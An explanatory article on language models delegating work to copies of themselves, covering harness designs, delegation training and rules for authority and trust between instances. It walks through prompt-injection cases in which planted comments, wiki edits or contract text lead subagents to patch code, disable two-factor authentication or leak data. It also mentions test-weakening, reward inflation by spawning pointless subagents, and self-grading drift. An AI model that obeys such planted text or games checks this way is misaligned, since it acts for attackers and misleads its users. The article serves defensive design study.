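# Recursive self-delegation: when a language model spawns copies of itself as subagents

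## How a model delegates work to copies of itself

In recursive self-delegation, a language model working on a task starts copies of itself and gives them parts of the work. Those copies can start their own copies, so a single request can grow into a tree of copies. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer this today, and several research groups have begun to train models to do it better. It also raises the question of how much a copy should defer to the instructions and results it receives from another copy.

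### Models, instances and contexts

A *model*, in the strict sense, is a set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that stay fixed while the model runs. An *instance* is one running conversation or task on those weights. Thousands of instances can run on the same weights at once, but information passes between them only when software carries text from one to another. An instance's *context* is everything it has received or produced so far, including its standing instructions, the user's messages, the files it has opened, and its own earlier output. The only other information available to the instance is what training left in the weights.

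Two instances of one model are copies in the sense that they have the same weights, and so the same skills and habits from training, but they can have different information and act differently. Suppose one instance has spent an hour rewriting a website's login system, and early on the user mentioned that sessions expire after ten minutes on purpose. A second instance, started a minute ago to check the work, doesn't have that remark in its context and may well flag the ten-minute expiry as a bug, as the first might have done without the remark. The two may also have different tools. Even identical contexts can lead to different answers, because a model normally draws each next word at random from a weighted list.

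A model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness* or *scaffold*, turns some of that text into action: it runs tool calls, starts new instances and enforces limits. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and identifies five in which the model can start secondary agents, each through a different mechanism. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, the model has tools for starting, messaging, resuming and closing other agents, and decides when to use them. In OpenCode, the developers define a short list of specialist agents and what each may access, and the model can only choose from that list.

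### A code review, step by step

In the earlier login example, a person working in Claude Code has had a model rewrite the login system and now asks for a review before saving the change permanently. The person is a *principal*, a party whose instructions an instance should give weight to. The operator, the company that deploys a model in its product, is also a principal. The instance the person is talking to becomes the *orchestrator* because it will give part of the task to another instance, the *subagent*.

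1. The orchestrator writes a task message, something like "Review the uncommitted changes in the login module for security problems." Whatever it leaves out here, the subagent will not know. In this case it has left out the remark about the ten-minute expiry.
2. The harness starts the subagent. The orchestrator's request is only a line of text that names a tool; the harness reads it, opens a new instance and fills the new context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation page for this feature, an ordinary subagent begins with a prompt of its own, the task message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. The earlier conversation does not come along, and neither do the files that the orchestrator has already read.
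3. The subagent works. Anthropic's sample reviewer has tools for searching and reading files plus a command shell, and its prompt tells it to list the recent changes first and then look for things like exposed passwords and missing error handling. The documentation describes this reviewer as read-only because it lacks the editing tools. That is a little generous, since a shell can change files too, and so the prompt and the session's permission rules have to do some of the work.
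4. The subagent may start subagents of its own, if its tool list allows it. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that sends out one verifier for each finding. Say the reviewer suspects four bugs and starts four verifiers, each with a single suspicion to confirm or refute. Its *fan-out*, the number of subagents that it starts, is then four.
5. A summary returns. The verifiers report to the reviewer, the reviewer drops two false alarms, and the orchestrator receives a short list of problems in order of urgency. The files, the shell output and the wrong guesses stay behind in contexts that the orchestrator never reads.

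A parent sends instructions to its children, and they send back reports. A child should normally follow its instructions, but the parent should treat a report as information about what the child found. If the reviewer's report contains the sentence "now delete the old user table", the orchestrator has no duty to delete anything. The reviewer may have picked up the sentence from a file that somebody planted. For this reason, Claude Code's harness adds a header to returning reports stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside them carry no authority from the user.

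### Fresh context or fork

The reviewer above started with a fresh context. A *fork* is a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's whole context instead. In Claude Code, fresh subagents and forks differ as follows.

| | Fresh subagent | Fork |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Conversation so far | None of it, only the task message | All of it |
| Standing instructions and tools | Its own | The parent's |
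| Model | The parent's by default, but a developer can choose another | The parent's |
| Cost of starting | Has to gather background again | Reuses the parent's stored prompt, so it costs less when the task needs that background |

A fork is useful when a task needs too much background to explain, or when several attempts should start from the same point. It seems to be the wrong choice for a review, because a fork of the instance that wrote the login code would start with every reason that instance had for thinking the code was correct. Anthropic's practical guide *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh subagent for reviews because it does not inherit the assumptions or blind spots of the main conversation. A fresh subagent does avoid blind spots that came from the conversation, but it shares those that came from training, because they are in the weights. These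 shared blind spots are one source of *correlated failure*, the tendency of instances to fail on the same tasks more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The table also shows that a subagent need not be a copy of the model that spawns it. Developers often send simple work to a smaller, cheaper model, and self-delegation is only the default when nobody chooses a different one.

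### Why developers do it, and how it moved into training

A model usually delegates to save space in its context. It can read only a limited amount at once, and its work gets worse well before it reaches that limit, a decline that *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) calls "context rot". If a test run prints thousands of lines and only three matter, a subagent can read them all and return those three. Subagents can also work in parallel, as when four verifiers run at once. Rombaut adds specialisation as a reason, with different prompts and permissions for different jobs. But every subagent uses computing time, and Anthropic advises against delegating small tasks, steps that each need the full output of the previous one, and edits by two subagents to the same file.

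The early systems relied on prompting for all of this. Developers told an existing model that it could delegate and left the rest to it. The best-known design of this kind is the recursive language model of Zhang and colleagues. Its harness stores a long document as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context, and gives the model little more than the document's length. The model then writes code that cuts the text into slices, calls a language model on each slice, in a loop if need be, and stores the answers in other variables. When the code sets a variable named "Final", the run ends and the user receives that variable's value. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such recursion as a stack of frames, like the function calls in a program. The running instance sees only the top frame and passes down only an answer when it finishes.

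The gains were large on some tasks. On OOLONG-Pairs, a test in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 58.0 with one level of sub-calls and 76.0 with three. On a test of questions over 1,000 documents, however, the same set-up scored 88.0 without sub-calls and 91.3 with them, so most of the benefit there came from keeping the text outside the context rather than from delegation. The sub-calls in the GPT-5 runs also went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, so these runs were recursive but not strictly self-delegation.

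Deeper recursion did not always improve results. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scores on questions about code fell from 66.0 without sub-calls to 44.0 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors in the model's code, which each further level repeated. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, reports redundant sub-calls, broken output formats and sharply rising token counts.

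Models can be trained to delegate. As a first step, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 example runs from a larger one, which improved its scores by a median of 28%. They trained only the root, the instance at the top. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method, RAO, that trains every node of the tree at once. RAO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The same weights run at every node, so one model has to learn how to solve a task, when to delegate, what to write in the task message and what to do with the answers.

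Each node gets a reward for its own work and can get a bonus for its children's:

reward = own success + λ × (average success of its immediate children)

With λ at 0.4, a node that solves its task and has two children, one successful and one not, earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The bonus depends on the share of children that succeed. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful children instead, the model learned to start many subagents on easy, pointless subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. They needed the bonus on only one of their three benchmarks and set λ to zero on the others. Training then compares each node's reward with the average result of other attempts at the same root task. It gives every level of the tree equal weight so that the many instances at the bottom don't outweigh the few at the top. In a test on the first benchmark below,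 the full method solved 89% of tasks, while a version without the weighting or separate rewards for subagents solved 61%.

The benchmarks were TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which making one item requires making others first; Oolong-Real, questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions; and DeepDive, research questions that take a chain of web searches. On each benchmark, the group compared the delegating model with a single agent it had trained without delegation. The model had 4 billion parameters for TextCraft-Synth and DeepDive, and 30 billion for Oolong-Real.

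| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agent | Seconds per task, single / recursive |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| TextCraft-Synth, context of 8,000 tokens | 24% solved | 95% solved | 7.1 / 9.9 |
| TextCraft-Synth, ample context | 73% solved | 96% solved | 35.7 / 19.8 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 average score | 0.320 average score | 12.6 / 175.4 |
| DeepDive | 24% solved | 40% solved | 13.3 / 233.0 |

(The times cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded.)

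The TextCraft-Synth result is the most convincing. After training only on tasks of medium difficulty, the recursive agent solved 88% of hard tasks when given ample context, compared with 20% for the single agent. It was also 2.5 times faster because most of its subagents ran in parallel. But crafting is close to an ideal case, because every task breaks cleanly into smaller tasks of the same kind. In DeepDive questions, each step depends on the previous one, so only 1.6% of delegations ran in parallel and the recursive agent took about 18 times as long as the single agent. It also took 121 steps compared with the single agent's 5, so some of its gain may come from the extra steps. The gain is also only eight questions out of 50. On Oolong-Real, the single agent could not fit a whole transcript into its context during training and fell back on keyword searches, which were quick but often wrong.

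A later experiment with the same 4-billion-parameter model, reported in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough estimate of how much the training added over prompting. Allowing the untrained model to delegate raised its success rate by 3.3 percentage points on a harder version of TextCraft-Synth and by 3.8 on a second text game, though it slightly lowered success on the easiest crafting tasks. Training with RAO raised the averages from 26% to 69% and from 17% to 52%, respectively.

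Lyu and colleagues then added a step in which the parent writes a scoring sheet before the child starts, and another instance of the same model grades the child's work against it. Their full method, which also rewards good task-splitting, reached 74% and 65%. They trained the model to write these sheets using outside checks of whether the subtask had succeeded, rather than relying on task rewards alone, because they worried that the grader and worker, which share the same weights, would drift together toward higher scores without better work. They tested only one small model on two synthetic games, but the worry applies whenever a model's work is graded by a copy of itself.

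### Authority, hops and depth

None of these experiments had to deal with permission, because the agents only crafted imaginary items and answered questions, which could not hurt anyone. In the code review, permission matters. An instance's *authority* is what it may do or instruct others to do. Authority is separate from reliability, so a reviewer can be very good at finding bugs and have no authority to fix them. It is also separate from *role*, the position an instance holds in a delegation (orchestrator, reviewer, worker), whatever model runs it. Whether authority should follow from role is disputed.

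*Attenuation* is the rule that authority must not grow when an instance passes it on. Claude Code partly follows this rule. If the person has put the main conversation into a read-only planning mode, ordinary subagents stay in that mode whatever their own settings, and a subagent can skip permission prompts entirely only when the main conversation does. But Anthropic also lets a developer give a subagent outside tools that its parent lacks, such as control of a web browser. A subagent can also be set to accept file edits automatically while the main conversation still has to ask. Both break the rule if the subagent's authority is compared with its parent's. However, the extra authority seems to come from the person who set up the subagent, not from the parent, though this is less clear when Claude writes the set-up file at that person's request.

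One step of delegation from parent to child is a *hop*, and a subagent's *depth* is the number of hops between it and the first instance. In the review, the orchestrator is at depth 0, the reviewer at depth 1 and the verifiers at depth 2. Claude Code stops at depth 3 by default, while Gandhi and colleagues' agents went as deep as 10. At each hop, the parent restates the task in its own words, and the child summarizes its findings when it reports back. The person's remark about the ten-minute expiry would reach a verifier only if both restatements included it, and the orchestrator left it out of the first.

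This leaves three questions. The first is whether the orchestrator's authority over the reviewer comes only from its place in the tree or also from their shared weights. The second is whether an instance should trust a message less after ten hops than after one, or judge it afresh at every hop without relying on the sender's acceptance of it (*per-hop skepticism*). The third is whether identical weights excuse a copy from the scrutiny an unfamiliar agent would get, since a copy is in one way the most predictable colleague an instance could have but is also the most likely to miss the same bug.

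## The view that authority follows the role, not the model

In the login example, the reviewer takes its instructions from an orchestrator that runs on the same weights. According to the first view of what should pass between copies, the shared weights don't matter. The reviewer should follow the orchestrator because the orchestrator gave it the task, and should do the same if the orchestrator were another company's model or a person.

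Askell and Carlsmith state this view clearly in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and is used in Claude's training. Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators and users. Whether a party is an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. A developer who builds an app and then uses it can be both, and an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) can be an operator like any other.

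Askell and Carlsmith apply the same roles between copies. When Claude directs its own subagents, the orchestrator is the operator, the user or both for each of them. The subagents' output has the same standing as a search result or a shared document. If it contains instructions, the orchestrator should treat them as information and decide what to do based on what its own principals asked for.

Claude should treat a copy of itself acting as operator like any other operator, as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted manager. Claude should follow the operator's reasonable instructions even when the operator gives no reasons, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. For example, a subagent told to leave the payments folder alone should do so, while one told to delete the access logs would need to know much more first.

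The constitution also covers a case where a copy has no authority. Claude may be negotiating for one person with an agent that represents somebody else, and that agent may be another instance of Claude. The other instance is not a principal, so Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions. Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous too, and can treat it with suspicion if it turns adversarial. This is probably the best argument for the role view. If authority came with the weights, the two agents would owe each other some deference, and neither of the people they represent would want that.

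### One instance, two roles

The reviewer works under the orchestrator and oversees four verifiers. Suppose the orchestrator writes "check the session code as well", and a verifier's report later ends with the same words. Although both messages come from the same model, the orchestrator's is an instruction, while the verifier's is a suggestion that the reviewer can take up if it fits the task.

The reviewer's own messages are likewise instructions when sent to a verifier and reports when sent to the orchestrator. The reviewer is a principal and a subagent at the same time, so there is no single answer to how much authority "the model" has over itself.

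Supporters of the view can also point out that an instance usually can't check which weights produced a message, whereas the harness records which instance started which. Under this view, a developer can run the verifiers on a cheaper model without rewriting the rules about who may instruct whom. Training gave the model the skill to change the login system, but its permission to do so came from the person who asked for the change.

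The constitution's passage on orchestrators is short, however, and leaves a gap. Operators can unlock some behaviour that users can't, and an operator can raise a user's trust only as far as its own level. Suppose a user with ordinary standing claims to be a security researcher. The orchestrator finds this plausible and writes "the user is an authorized security researcher" into a subagent's system prompt. The subagent then treats the user's unverified claim as a statement from its operator, which gives the claim more authority than it had when the user made it.

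Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude about text in a user's turn that claims to come from the operator and would unlock something, but that warning doesn't help here because the text really did come from the subagent's operator. The orchestrator might be careful enough not to write the sentence, but the passage sets no limit on what an orchestrator can hand down. Askell and Carlsmith write that they will likely give more detailed guidance on such settings.

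### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) takes much the same position in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the counterpart to Anthropic's constitution. Every message in a conversation has a role, which determines how much authority its instructions have. System messages come from OpenAI and rank above developer messages, which rank above user messages. Assistant messages, which the model writes, and tool messages, which contain the results of tool calls, have no authority by default. The application sets the role of each message, and the model can't.

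Copies are an especially clear case of the role view, because whether the same sentence from the same weights has authority depends on the role the harness gives it. A parent's task message is text that a model wrote. If the harness passed it to the child as an assistant message, the child would have no reason to obey it. For the child to treat it as an instruction, the harness has to enter it as a user or developer message.

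A higher-ranking instruction can give tool results authority. If a user told the orchestrator to apply whatever the reviewer recommends, for example, the reviewer's report would have authority that came from the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a clarification in the October edition under which a relevant tool output can also have implicit authority, if following it fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

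One of the Spec's examples shows a limit on delegated authority. A user sends the assistant to a company wiki page for new security procedures, where an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should ask the user before following it. If the same instruction appeared in a reviewer's report, the orchestrator should presumably ask too.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about subagents specifically. It lists spawning them as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and self-modification, and prohibits all of these unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize them. An assistant that delegates must also make sure that its subagents, and their subagents, work under the same *scope*, which is an agreement with the user about which goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Later changes to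 the scope, including an order to stop work, apply to the assistant and every subagent below it. OpenAI has updated the Spec at least twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its notes on those updates list no change to the rules on subagents, though both mention small edits without describing them.

A shared scope partly closes the gap in Anthropic's passage, since nothing lower in the tree can enlarge what the user agreed to at the top. But the same scope covers the whole tree, so if the user agreed to deployment, a reviewer that only needs to read files still works under a scope that includes deployment, unless somebody narrows it. OpenAI also makes the delegating assistant responsible for keeping its subagents in scope, and that assistant may be the instance that just read the attacker's line on the wiki. The Spec does recommend recording scopes in a structured form that the platform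 can check.

### Taking the overlap

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a rule that can narrow authority at every hop and that leaves the model out of the calculation:

child's scope = parent's scope ⊓ scope of the child's role

A scope here lists the resources an instance may touch, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform. The symbol ⊓ stands for overlap. The child gets only the resources, action types and data classes that appear in both its parent's scope and its role's. The child is also bound by every forbidden combination in either scope, because more prohibitions make a narrower scope. Infrastructure outside the model computes the result.

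In a code review with three levels, looking only at actions, it works out as follows.

| Instance | What its role allows | What it gets |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Root orchestrator | read, write, test, deploy | read, write, test, deploy |
| Reviewer, started by the root | read, test | read, test |
| Worker, started by the reviewer | read, test, write | read, test |

The root could write and the worker's role allows writing, but the worker can't write because the reviewer between them couldn't. Applying the formula at each hop limits an instance to the permissions shared by the root's scope and every role on the path down to that instance, so if one instance lacks a permission, none of its descendants can have it.

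Without the parent's term in the formula, the worker would get everything its role allows, including write access. The reviewer couldn't edit a file itself, but it could start a worker and tell it to. Suppose somebody has planted a comment in the login code saying that reviewers should have a worker apply the patch below. The reviewer follows the comment and starts the worker, which applies the patch because the instruction comes from its principal and falls within its role. A read-only reviewer has then caused a change to the code, although neither instance exceeded its role.

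Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a party with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The rule that authority follows the role is therefore incomplete. Role can decide who instructs whom, but how much authority an instruction carries must also depend on the path it took.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, reach nearly the same rule from a different starting point. Their system sits outside the model and issues grants. Each grant names a holder, a purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations, the places the data may go (*sinks*) and the number of further levels of delegation it allows. A parent can create a child grant only on these conditions:

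- the child's purpose falls within the parent's purpose
- the child's data labels, operations and sinks all appear in the parent's grant
- the child's remaining depth is strictly smaller than the parent's.

In their example, an orchestrator has to summarize a confidential contract. It may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and its output may go to the user or to an internal store. It creates a formatter that may only transform and transmit, and only to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The system refuses if the orchestrator requests a formatter that can reach that address, and it blocks an existing formatter from sending anything there. Cancelling the orchestrator's grant also cancels every grant below it, so a worker that resumes late can't keep using authority from a cancelled task.

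When a parent requests too many permissions for a child, Muruaga's formula removes the excess and lets the child run, while DelegateGuard rejects the request. Rejection seems better for the person waiting for the work, since a worker with reduced permissions may get halfway through a fix before finding that it can't save the file. The rules so far would treat the reviewer's request for a worker with read, test and write permissions as follows.

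| Rule | Result |
| :- | :- |
| Role alone | Worker with read, test and write |
| One scope for the whole tree, as in OpenAI's Model Spec | Write is allowed, because the user agreed to it for the task as a whole |
| Overlap, as in Muruaga | Worker with read and test |
| Subset check, as in Tran-Truong and colleagues | No worker until the reviewer drops write from the request |

### The evidence for narrowing

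The main support for the overlap rule is a short proof. The overlap of two lists can't contain anything that is missing from either, so a child can't have a resource or an action that its parent lacked, and the same goes for the child's children. Muruaga also proves a stronger result that covers a shared budget for damage. In a test of 99 chains, two to eight hops long, Muruaga's system correctly admitted 23 and denied 76. These tests show only that the code does what Muruaga's definitions require, not that people will write sensible roles.

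In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga imitated a model that an attacker fully controls by inserting the attacker's tool call into runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of these runs without the system, depending on the domain, and in none with it. Muruaga credits this to forbidden combinations, approval checks and a declaration of what the task is for, not to narrowing between parent and child. With the whole set of checks in place, the model completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the user's tasks, or 8.6 fewer when a simulated human could approve the actions that needed approval.

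Tran-Truong and colleagues tested delegation more directly. They crossed five office workflows with three ways of planting an instruction and three kinds of failure, one of which was a child grant with more authority than its parent's. Each of the 45 resulting attack cases had a harmless version, to catch a system that blocks everything. Two open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 runs with planted instructions, and DelegateGuard blocked all of those proposals. A rule against passing on extra authority would have done little good as just a line in those models' prompts.

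DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component to turn the user's request into the first grant. If that grant is too broad, the system still enforces it as written.

### Clones with the same role

The overlap rule works because the reviewer's role is smaller than the orchestrator's, but a subagent's role often isn't smaller than its parent's. In the multi-agent beta of OpenAI's developer API, subagents share the original request's model and available tools. ZeroClaw, an agent framework, has a command that runs the same agent again as a child. According to ZeroClaw Labs' *Delegation & SubAgents*, the child by default has its parent's name, security policy, access to memory, model provider and tools.

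For such a clone, the formula returns the parent's scope unchanged, because the overlap of a list with itself is the same list. After eight hops, the last clone can still deploy. The role view still holds in that the clone takes instructions from its parent and the parent receives its report as information. But the part of the view that should limit damage no longer does, so a clone that reads one poisoned file can do whatever the root could do.

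The natural fix is to define roles more narrowly, by task. "Reviewer" is too broad, and "reviewer of the login module, for this request" would be better. DelegateGuard supports this with purposes, which are strings arranged in a hierarchy. The formatter's purpose sits below the contract summary's, and a grant can be limited to one class of data even when the operations stay the same. DelegateGuard's depth condition also guarantees that a child's grant differs from its parent's, if only because the child can delegate one level less. But somebody still has to write the narrower role for each subtask, and developers often spawn a general-purpose clone because they didn't want to plan the subtasks in advance.

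### Forks and inherited permission

A fork copies its parent's context, including the user's messages, so those messages appear to be addressed to the fork. Suppose the user told the orchestrator "yes, go ahead and deploy when the tests pass", and the orchestrator then forks itself three times to try three repairs. Four instances now have a genuine permission to deploy in their contexts, but the user meant it for one deployment.

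A fork that has to work out its role from its own conversation has good reason to think it is the orchestrator, because the only evidence to the contrary is whatever the harness adds at the end. The role view works for forks only if the harness records which instance holds which role, instead of leaving instances to infer it from the text.

The same goes for permissions. In Muruaga's system, an action whose impact is high enough needs an approval token. Each token works once, in one session, for one exact action and its parameters. The orchestrator and its three forks could all have the user's "yes" in their contexts, but only the first to use the token could deploy. The overlap formula wouldn't have helped, because a fork in Claude Code has its parent's tools and so, in effect, its parent's role.

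### Roles that the parent invents

In OpenCode, developers write the list of specialist agents in advance. In other systems, the parent describes the child it wants, so it controls the role term in the formula and can write "you are the release manager, with full access".

If authority depended on role alone, any instance could create a child with any authority it cared to describe. The overlap limits the child to the authority its parent has, so the worst a parent can do is create a child with as much authority as it has. But the formula doesn't require the parent to grant less, and a parent under time pressure or an attacker's influence may well grant everything. An impressive title could also give a child's report more weight than it deserves, and the formula doesn't prevent that.

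In Claude Code, a developer can give a subagent a tool that its parent lacks, such as control of a web browser. Under Muruaga's formula, the subagent would lose the browser, but the arrangement can be sensible. It is good practice to keep a browser away from the instance that has all the user's files in its context, and to give the browser to a small subagent that has none of them.

The formula uses one scope for both what an instance may do and what it may pass on. An orchestrator that only plans would therefore need the right to deploy in order to start a deployer. The instance at the top would need every permission that any instance below it might need, so the formula would do little to limit authority.

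A system could separate permission to do something from permission to start a subagent that can do it. The person would limit the permissions of the whole tree and specify which instances may start which kinds of child, so the orchestrator could start a deployer without being able to deploy. The browser subagent would then break no rule. This is still the role view, but it depends on who writes the role definitions. If the model can write a subagent's set-up file itself, it can give its child a wider role than its own, which is the read-only reviewer's workaround with one more step.

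### Permitted actions that do harm

Two copies can each stay within their roles and still cause harm together. For example, one is allowed to read confidential documents but not send email, and another is allowed to send email but not read the documents. The first passes a summary to the second, which emails it to an outsider.

This is why Muruaga's scopes include forbidden combinations of actions. The harness keeps one history for the whole session, so once any instance has read a confidential document, the harness can block every instance from sending mail outside. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the complete list of combinations stopped all 544 attempts at data theft. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can still get through by splitting the two actions across separate sessions.

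Other attacks work without a forbidden combination. In the AgentDojo runs with an attacker's call inserted, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded despite the system, and in 14 of those the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task. Most of the 14 created a calendar event. If the role includes creating calendar events, a check on action types can't distinguish the wrong event from the right one. Similarly, Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders.

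A reviewer is permitted to send its report, but the report may be wrong. The orchestrator has no duty to obey the report but must still decide how much to believe it. The fact that a copy of the orchestrator wrote the report might matter to that decision.

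## The view that a copy earns more trust than a stranger

The orchestrator has to decide how much of the reviewer's report to believe. According to a rival to the role view, it should believe more of the report because a copy wrote it. It should also give copies wider permissions, fewer checks and more benefit of the doubt than it would give a stranger, such as another company's agent it has never dealt with.

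The word "trust" covers three different things here, and shared weights bear on them differently.

| Kind of trust | Question about the reviewer | What shared weights show |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Good intentions | Is it trying to do what the user wants? | Something, because training shaped its values |
| Accuracy | Is its report right? | Something, because training set its skills |
| Authority | May it delete the old user table? | Nothing |

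*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, similarly separates authentication, which establishes who an agent is, from authorization, which determines what it may do. Even perfect proof that the reviewer is a copy would only authenticate it.

The case for trusting copies therefore has to rest on intentions and accuracy. Four arguments support it.

### The same training

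An orchestrator knows a good deal about a copy before reading any of its output. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), Hallie explains that choosing a model means choosing a set of fixed weights, and with them an overall range of capability. Her advice is for developers picking a model, but the point also applies to copies, which share the same weights. If the orchestrator is good at finding security bugs, so is a copy it assigns to review code. The copy also has the same values, since both instances had the same training.

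The argument is strongest from the user's side. The user has already decided to rely on the orchestrator's weights, perhaps after months of good work from that model. That work is also evidence about the reviewer, which has the same weights. An unfamiliar model would have to earn the user's trust from the beginning.

But knowing a copy better than a stranger isn't always a reason to trust it more. If a model often mixes up time zones, shared weights are a reason to doubt a reviewing copy's calculation of when sessions expire, and a stranger with a good record on time zones deserves more belief. Askell and Carlsmith already want Claude to judge other inputs by their reliability. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool and should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. It can judge a copy's report the same way, by the model's record on that kind of task.

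Intentions are harder to judge. Askell and Carlsmith concede that training is far from perfect and that any given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. Every copy of that version would share them, including the orchestrator deciding whom to trust. The reviewer's agreement therefore can't help the orchestrator detect the problem. Shared values should reassure users only to the extent that they have separate grounds for trusting the orchestrator.

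Weights also don't fully determine how an instance behaves. In Claude Code, a developer can give each subagent its own effort level, which, according to Hallie, controls how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking back. A reviewer on low effort might read three files where the orchestrator would have read thirty. A subagent's context may also contain something that changes its goal.

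### No rival client

A stranger may be working for somebody else. If an orchestrator asks a travel company's booking agent for the cheapest flight, that agent may have instructions to favour flights that pay a commission. A copy that the orchestrator spawns as a reviewer works for the same person as the orchestrator, so neither has a client who gains from misleading the other.

This is a good reason to trust the reviewer's intentions, but it depends on the reviewer's place in the tree and has little to do with its weights. A reviewer running on another company's model would still have no rival client. The two Claude instances in the earlier negotiation example do have rival clients, even though they share the same weights. The argument therefore supports trusting one's own subagents, whatever model they run on.

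It also assumes that the tree has only one client. But South points out that agents can work in shared codebases and chat channels, where several people with different permissions share one context. Suppose a manager and a new colleague both use an agent in such a channel, and only the manager is allowed to see salaries. A subagent that treats every request from its parent as coming from the same client could reveal the salaries to the colleague.

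Subagents working for the same user can still have conflicting tasks. A subagent told to get the tests passing can succeed by weakening a test, and its report is then likely to play down what it did. If a copy follows an instruction that an attacker planted in a file, it is in effect working for the attacker, even though the harness still records it as working for the user.

### The parent could do it anyway

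The orchestrator in the login example can deploy the website and the reviewer can't. Some would say that the restriction achieves nothing. What the whole tree can do is the union of what its instances can do:

power of the tree = parent's permissions ∪ child's permissions

If a subagent's permissions all come from its parent's list, the two together have only the permissions the parent already had. When an orchestrator can deploy, withholding that permission from a reviewer it spawns makes the reviewer less useful without reducing what the system can do. Since both have the same weights, the reviewer seems no more likely than the orchestrator to misuse the permission.

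A practical point comes from capability security, an approach to computer security in which a permission takes the form of an unforgeable token that its holder can pass on. Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that people work around bans on delegation. Someone who may not pass on a permission can instead share a password or carry out requests for the party that lacks the permission. The reviewer, which can't edit files, could similarly put a patch in its report for the orchestrator to apply.

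The formula is correct, but it measures only what the tree could do. The danger also depends on which instance an attacker fools, and the child may have read hostile text that the parent never saw. Anthropic gives a related reason for scanning subagents' reports: a subagent may have read files, web pages or command output that the user never reviewed.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the reviewer and its verifiers read 50 outside files between them, and each file has an independent 1% chance of containing an instruction that takes over whichever instance reads it. The chance that the attacker controls at least one instance is

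1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If every subagent is allowed to deploy, the attacker has a 39% chance of being able to deploy. If only the orchestrator is allowed to deploy, and it reads none of these files, the attacker has to get the instruction into a report and then past the orchestrator. The agents' combined permissions are the same in both cases.

The restriction is still useful when the orchestrator acts as a go-between, because the orchestrator can refuse. It has the user's remark about the ten-minute expiry in its context, so it can notice that the reviewer's patch would undo something the user wanted. In Claude Code it can also ask the user, which an ordinary subagent can't do because the harness removes the tool for asking questions. The orchestrator may still approve a bad patch, but its review provides a second chance to catch the problem.

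Karp argues for narrow permissions. He describes someone who may both query and update a database but has reached the limit on further delegation. They want to run a query with a program that they only half trust. They can't give it query-only permission, so they are tempted to share their own credential, which also allows updates. The log then no longer shows which of them did what. A reviewer that could give its verifiers a weaker version of its own permissions would avoid both problems.

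This does count against DelegateGuard's limit on further levels of delegation, since an instance at the limit can't pass on even a weaker grant. Karp would replace hard limits with a request such as "please do not delegate", ask for a justification when someone goes against it, and log the exceptions. He reasons that most people want to follow a policy unless it stops them doing their job. That seems right for colleagues, but an instance acting on a planted instruction isn't trying to follow the policy, and it could write a convincing justification.

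### The cost of doubt

The login review's six instances send five task messages down and five reports back. Checking each message with a fresh instance would add ten checkers to the six workers, and each checker would use tokens and time.

Doubt also leads to refusals. A verifier whose task is to confirm that the login accepts an expired session may mistake the task for an attack, because it can't see the conversation in which the user asked for a security review. Askell and Carlsmith make the general point, not specific to copies, that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe" and that the risks of too much caution are as real to Anthropic as the risks of harm.

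Extra checks can reduce security. South describes a user with dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day. If each decision needs approval, the user starts approving by reflex.

These costs are real, but they are the same whoever wrote the message. A check on a stranger's report takes as many tokens as a check on a copy's, so the argument favours copies only if their messages need less checking for some other reason. Roughly, a check is worth its price when

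chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × damage > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of reports contain a serious mistake and a 20-cent check catches half of those mistakes. If the mistake would cost $5 to fix, the check saves an average of 5 cents per report and isn't worth doing. If it would delete a live customer table and cost $10,000, the check saves an average of $100 per report.

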